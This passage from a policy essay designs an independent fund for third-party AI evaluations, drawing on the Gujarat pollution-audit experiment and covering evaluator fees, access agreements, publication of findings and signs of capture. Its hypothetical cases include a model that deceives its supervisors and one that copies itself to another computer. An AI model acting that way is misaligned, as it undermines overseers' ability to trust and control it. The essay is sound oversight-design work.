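| The developer chooses, and picks C | 38% |
| Random draw among all three | 50% |
| Random draw between B and C, because A has a conflict | 48% |
| Random draw between A and B, because C lacks skill | 57% |
| A and B both evaluate, separately | 81% |

Excluding A makes the result slightly worse, because C then gets half the work instead of a third. It would help only if A held back more than about 41% of the flaws it found. Hiring both A and B works best, but costs twice as much. The 81% also holds only if A and B miss flaws independently, which they won't if they run the same tests.

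Nobody knows these percentages for real evaluators. The example also leaves out public trust, which a visible conflict damages even if A is honest. Still, a strict conflict rule can do harm when there are few experts. For the first few years, a fund should probably set a minimum level of skill, let B lead, and use A's specialists as advisers who disclose their past jobs. C could join as a junior partner, since it won't improve without work. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for auditors that lack some of the expertise they need.

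### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on assigning and paying evaluators comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the group the experiment studied hired and paid a private firm, which visited in three seasons to measure the plant's pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly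 $480). A proper audit usually cost more than that, so auditors were apparently skipping some measurements.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, took part in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random, 233 in all, and changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool. The fee was flat and fixed in advance, and it was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
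3. An independent technical agency re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Its staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by the re-checks.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the technical agencies also visited a random sample of these plants so that the researchers could check the accuracy of the reports in both groups.

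Where plants chose their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. In the treatment group, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely, a reduction of 80%. Firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully at plants in the treatment group, so the improvement can't be due simply to more honest firms getting the work.

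Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's about six months after the last audit visit (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

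The experiment can't show how much of this came from central payment, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. Random assignment meant a plant couldn't dismiss its auditor for an unfavorable report. Re-checks made false reports riskier. The fee was above the market rate, so auditors had more to lose if the regulator withdrew their certificates. Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments improved reporting on their own.

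A longer report for the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describes a second test. The researchers hired recently retired staff of the regulator to inspect half of a larger sample of plants more often, raising inspections from about two a year to four. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

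### What carries over to AI

*The PCAOB as Third Party Payer* (2019) applied the Gujarat design to company audits, with the American audit regulator as the payer. AI evaluation has the same problem, since a developer that hires its own evaluator can replace it. The most useful Gujarat result for AI is the comparison of the same audit firms under two sets of rules, because it suggests that honest reporting depends on more than finding honest people. The old system also gives reason for caution about rotation, since its three-year limit made plants change auditors but let them choose the next one, and the false reports continued.

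The effect probably wouldn't be the same size in AI evaluation. Many Gujarat auditors were selling cheap reports, whereas METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so there may be less bias to remove. The plants also had to accept an auditor, while AI developers in most places can still refuse one. If a plant didn't submit an audit, the regulator could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

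AI evaluations are also harder to re-check than chimney measurements. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney in the same month should get similar numbers. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as an evaluation widens from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. If a second evaluator gets a different result, the first may have been careless or biased, or the two may have worded their tests differently.

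It is even less certain that more honest evaluations would make AI models safer in the way that more accurate reports reduced pollution. Plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on those reports. If nobody can punish a developer, more honest evaluations might embarrass it without making its models safer.

A fund that wants to rely on this evidence should adopt all of the experiment's measures together. If it paid evaluators centrally but let developers choose them and never re-checked their work, the experiment would offer little support for its design. Accuracy payments are the measure most likely to go wrong in AI. An evaluator whose pay depended on agreeing with a re-check would have an incentive to run the same tests as everyone else, and might miss a new kind of danger.

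### The fee and the access agreement

The fund should pay the $700,000 on fixed dates, say half at the start and half after twelve weeks, whatever the evaluator finds. A flat fee does create a temptation to do less work. If an evaluator could save $350,000 by skipping half of its tests, a 20% chance of a re-check that catches this four times out of five gives it a 16% chance of exposure. To make the shortcut a bad bet, exposure would have to cost it more than

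$350,000 ÷ 0.16 ≈ $2.2 million

or about three future evaluations. Losing its accreditation would cost a busy evaluator more than that. If each re-check costs half as much as the original evaluation, re-checking one in five adds only 10% to the bill.

The fund also has to choose the question, and a developer would prefer a harmless one. According to the British government's AI Security Institute, the French government's AI evaluation institute recommends starting, when time and money are short, by asking which results would affect a decision. By that test, the evaluation in our example should finish before the developer decides whether to release the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than people. The fund's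 board could reduce that risk by publishing its priorities each year and explaining which questions it turned down.

The developer should sign the access agreement before the fund draws the evaluator, so that it can't offer a friendly evaluator better terms than a strict one. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to have access to a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computers and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. The evaluators' access would depend on the audit's scope and level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers aim next for Level 2 of their four assurance levels, which would give evaluators more non-public information and make them rely less on what the company says. They don't think Levels 3 and 4 are technically feasible yet.

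Developers have good reason to protect trade secrets and security. The most sensitive material could go to only part of the team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could analyse or summarise records too sensitive to hand over, though the tools' mistakes would then be a problem, as they were in the Hugging Face investigation.

Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should be able to set their own measures and change the audit's scope if they discover something new. An evaluator testing for deception could then follow up evidence that the model had copied itself to another computer. If the agreement listed every permitted test in advance, the developer could call the extra investigation a breach.

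The agreement should also make it safe for employees to talk to the evaluators. In October, one of the researchers OpenAI had dismissed wrote that former colleagues worried about the company searching their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A clause could let employees answer any question within the scope of the evaluation and forbid the developer from disciplining them for it. The clause wouldn't protect an employee who gave secrets to a competitor.

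### After an unwelcome finding

Suppose that two weeks before the launch, the evaluator concludes that the model deceives its supervisors in one test out of ten. The evaluator has to be able to afford to publish this. The second half of its fee arrives on the due date regardless, but it also needs to know that it will have work next year. The fund could give each accredited evaluator a three-year contract with a guaranteed minimum income, and could end the contract only if an outside panel found misconduct. If the developer then denied all five people access for a year, the fund would still pay their $3.05 million and could ask them to test another company's models.

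The developer could also sue. It probably wouldn't win a defamation case over a careful report, but it could claim that the evaluator had revealed confidential information. The $10 million legal reserve would cover about two cases at $4 million each, and the fund would have to refill it quickly. The reserve has to pay lawyers from the first day, because an evaluator reimbursed only after winning may have to settle first. A lawyer from outside the fund should decide whether a case qualifies, because a board afraid of the developer could refuse to pay.

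The reserve shouldn't pay damages that an evaluator owes for inventing results, because the threat of those damages is one of the few things that keep evaluators honest. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose legal "safe harbours" for good-faith auditing, but only for auditors who follow established best practices, so that careless ones remain liable. The access agreement could also limit what the developer can claim for an accidental disclosure.

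Publication needs a timetable. The developer could get 15 business days to correct factual errors and request redactions, each for a reason listed in the agreement. If the evaluator disagreed, an arbitrator with technical knowledge would decide within ten more business days. The evaluator could publish anything the developer hadn't challenged by the deadline. The whole process would take at most five weeks, and each redaction would be marked in the published text, with a note on whether it affected the conclusions.

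Five weeks is too long when a launch is two weeks away, so the evaluator should be allowed to publish a one-paragraph conclusion immediately, without confidential details. For a security flaw that attackers could use, the developer might get up to 90 days to fix it, with a public notice that a finding exists. Some details should never be published. Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive material on biological, chemical and nuclear hazards, hacking datasets and methods for defeating a model's safeguards. The fund could show the withheld material to other accredited evaluators, so that the public isn't relying on one team's judgement.

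The developer's directors should receive the full, unredacted report on the same day as its managers. If the managers received it first, they could summarise it for the board in their own words. Directors also have a personal reason to read it, because in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, stockholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings. The agreement could require a written reply from the board within 30 days and let the evaluator meet the independent directors without executives present.

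This works only if the directors are willing to overrule management. At Anthropic, the co-founders have most of the votes on general matters, and at OpenAI, Sam Altman sits on the board. Brundage and colleagues also propose sending full reports to regulators in some cases, which would help if the regulator wanted them.

### When a developer refuses access

A fund can't make a developer give evaluators access, but it can publish each refusal, with the date of the request and the developer's reason, in the same form for every company. Readers could then see whether a developer refused everyone or only one strict evaluator. If the refusal breaches a promise of access in a funding agreement, the fund can go to arbitration and demand the remaining payments at once.

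The evaluator can meanwhile test the public version of the model through ordinary accounts. These tests will miss internal models, and the developer may close the accounts for breaches of its terms of use, which is another reason evaluators want safe harbours. The developer's customers and insurers may also have useful records. The evaluator's report should say how little the evaluator could see, so that a clean result doesn't look like approval.

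European law gives evaluators some leverage. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Kahn. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code specifies when independent assessments are required. If a developer refused a fund's evaluator, the fund could report this to the EU's AI Office. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, although the AI Act still applies to Meta. The code also doesn't require developers to accept the evaluator an American fund has chosen.

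Buyers may have more influence. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, with especially strong requirements for health and defence. If a large government contract required an evaluator that the developer hadn't chosen, refusing access would cost the developer money. Developers also see some value in outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum says they can help confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise. But it recommends them "where appropriate", and each developer would decide when that is.

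### Signs of capture

An evaluator or a fund is captured when its decisions come to favour the developers' interests. Capture rarely leaves direct evidence, but a fund can look for signs of it in its own records. The warning levels in this table are starting points that a fund would have to adjust with experience.

| Measure | How to calculate it | When to ask for an outside review |
|---|---|---|
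| One evaluator's share of work | Its fees divided by all fees over three years | Above 30%, or far above what a random draw would produce |
| Withheld reports | Reports unpublished six months after the work ended, divided by all completed evaluations | Above 10% |
| Disagreement on re-checks | Cases in which the first report was milder, divided by all disagreements | Well above half |
| Results near a danger threshold | Results just below the threshold compared with results just above it | Many more below |
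| Lost access | Refusals after critical reports compared with refusals after favourable ones | More refusals after critical reports |
| Job moves | Staff who join a developer within a year of evaluating it, divided by all who evaluated it | Above 5% |

One evaluator may get a large share of the work only because it has rare skills, so the fund should calculate the share separately for each specialty and find out whether anyone else applied. Withheld reports can also have an innocent cause, such as a security flaw that takes a long time to fix, but then the fund should be able to say so.

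Re-checks provide the most informative measure because honest errors should go in both directions. A $50 million budget could pay for about 60 evaluations like the one in the example and 12 re-checks, with some money left for the fund's own staff. Suppose the re-checks disagree with the original report in nine cases, and the original was milder in eight of them. If either direction were equally likely, a result this lopsided in favour of the developers would occur only about 2% of the time:

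(9 + 1) ÷ 2⁹ ≈ 0.02

This would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove bias, since the second evaluators might be better at finding problems. The fund could test that by having a third evaluator repeat a few of the cases without seeing either report.

The false readings just below Gujarat's legal limits suggest another check. Developers' safety policies set thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. If results across many evaluations often fell just below a threshold and hardly ever just above it, evaluators might be stopping their tests early or choosing the milder of two interpretations. Or developers might be limiting a model's training to stay below the threshold, which would be good if the model really were safer. With only a few major models a year, such a pattern could take several years to appear.

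The fund shouldn't be the only one checking the evaluators' work, because a captured board would have reason to accept an innocent explanation for what they missed. Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality, with public results. POGO suggests paying a bounty to a "red team" that finds problems an auditor missed. For AI, the bounty should require a demonstration that others can repeat, since a reward for every alarming claim would attract false ones.

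A fund should also be suspicious if its re-checks always match the original results. AI evaluations vary so much that perfect agreement would suggest the second evaluator had seen the first report or copied its tests.
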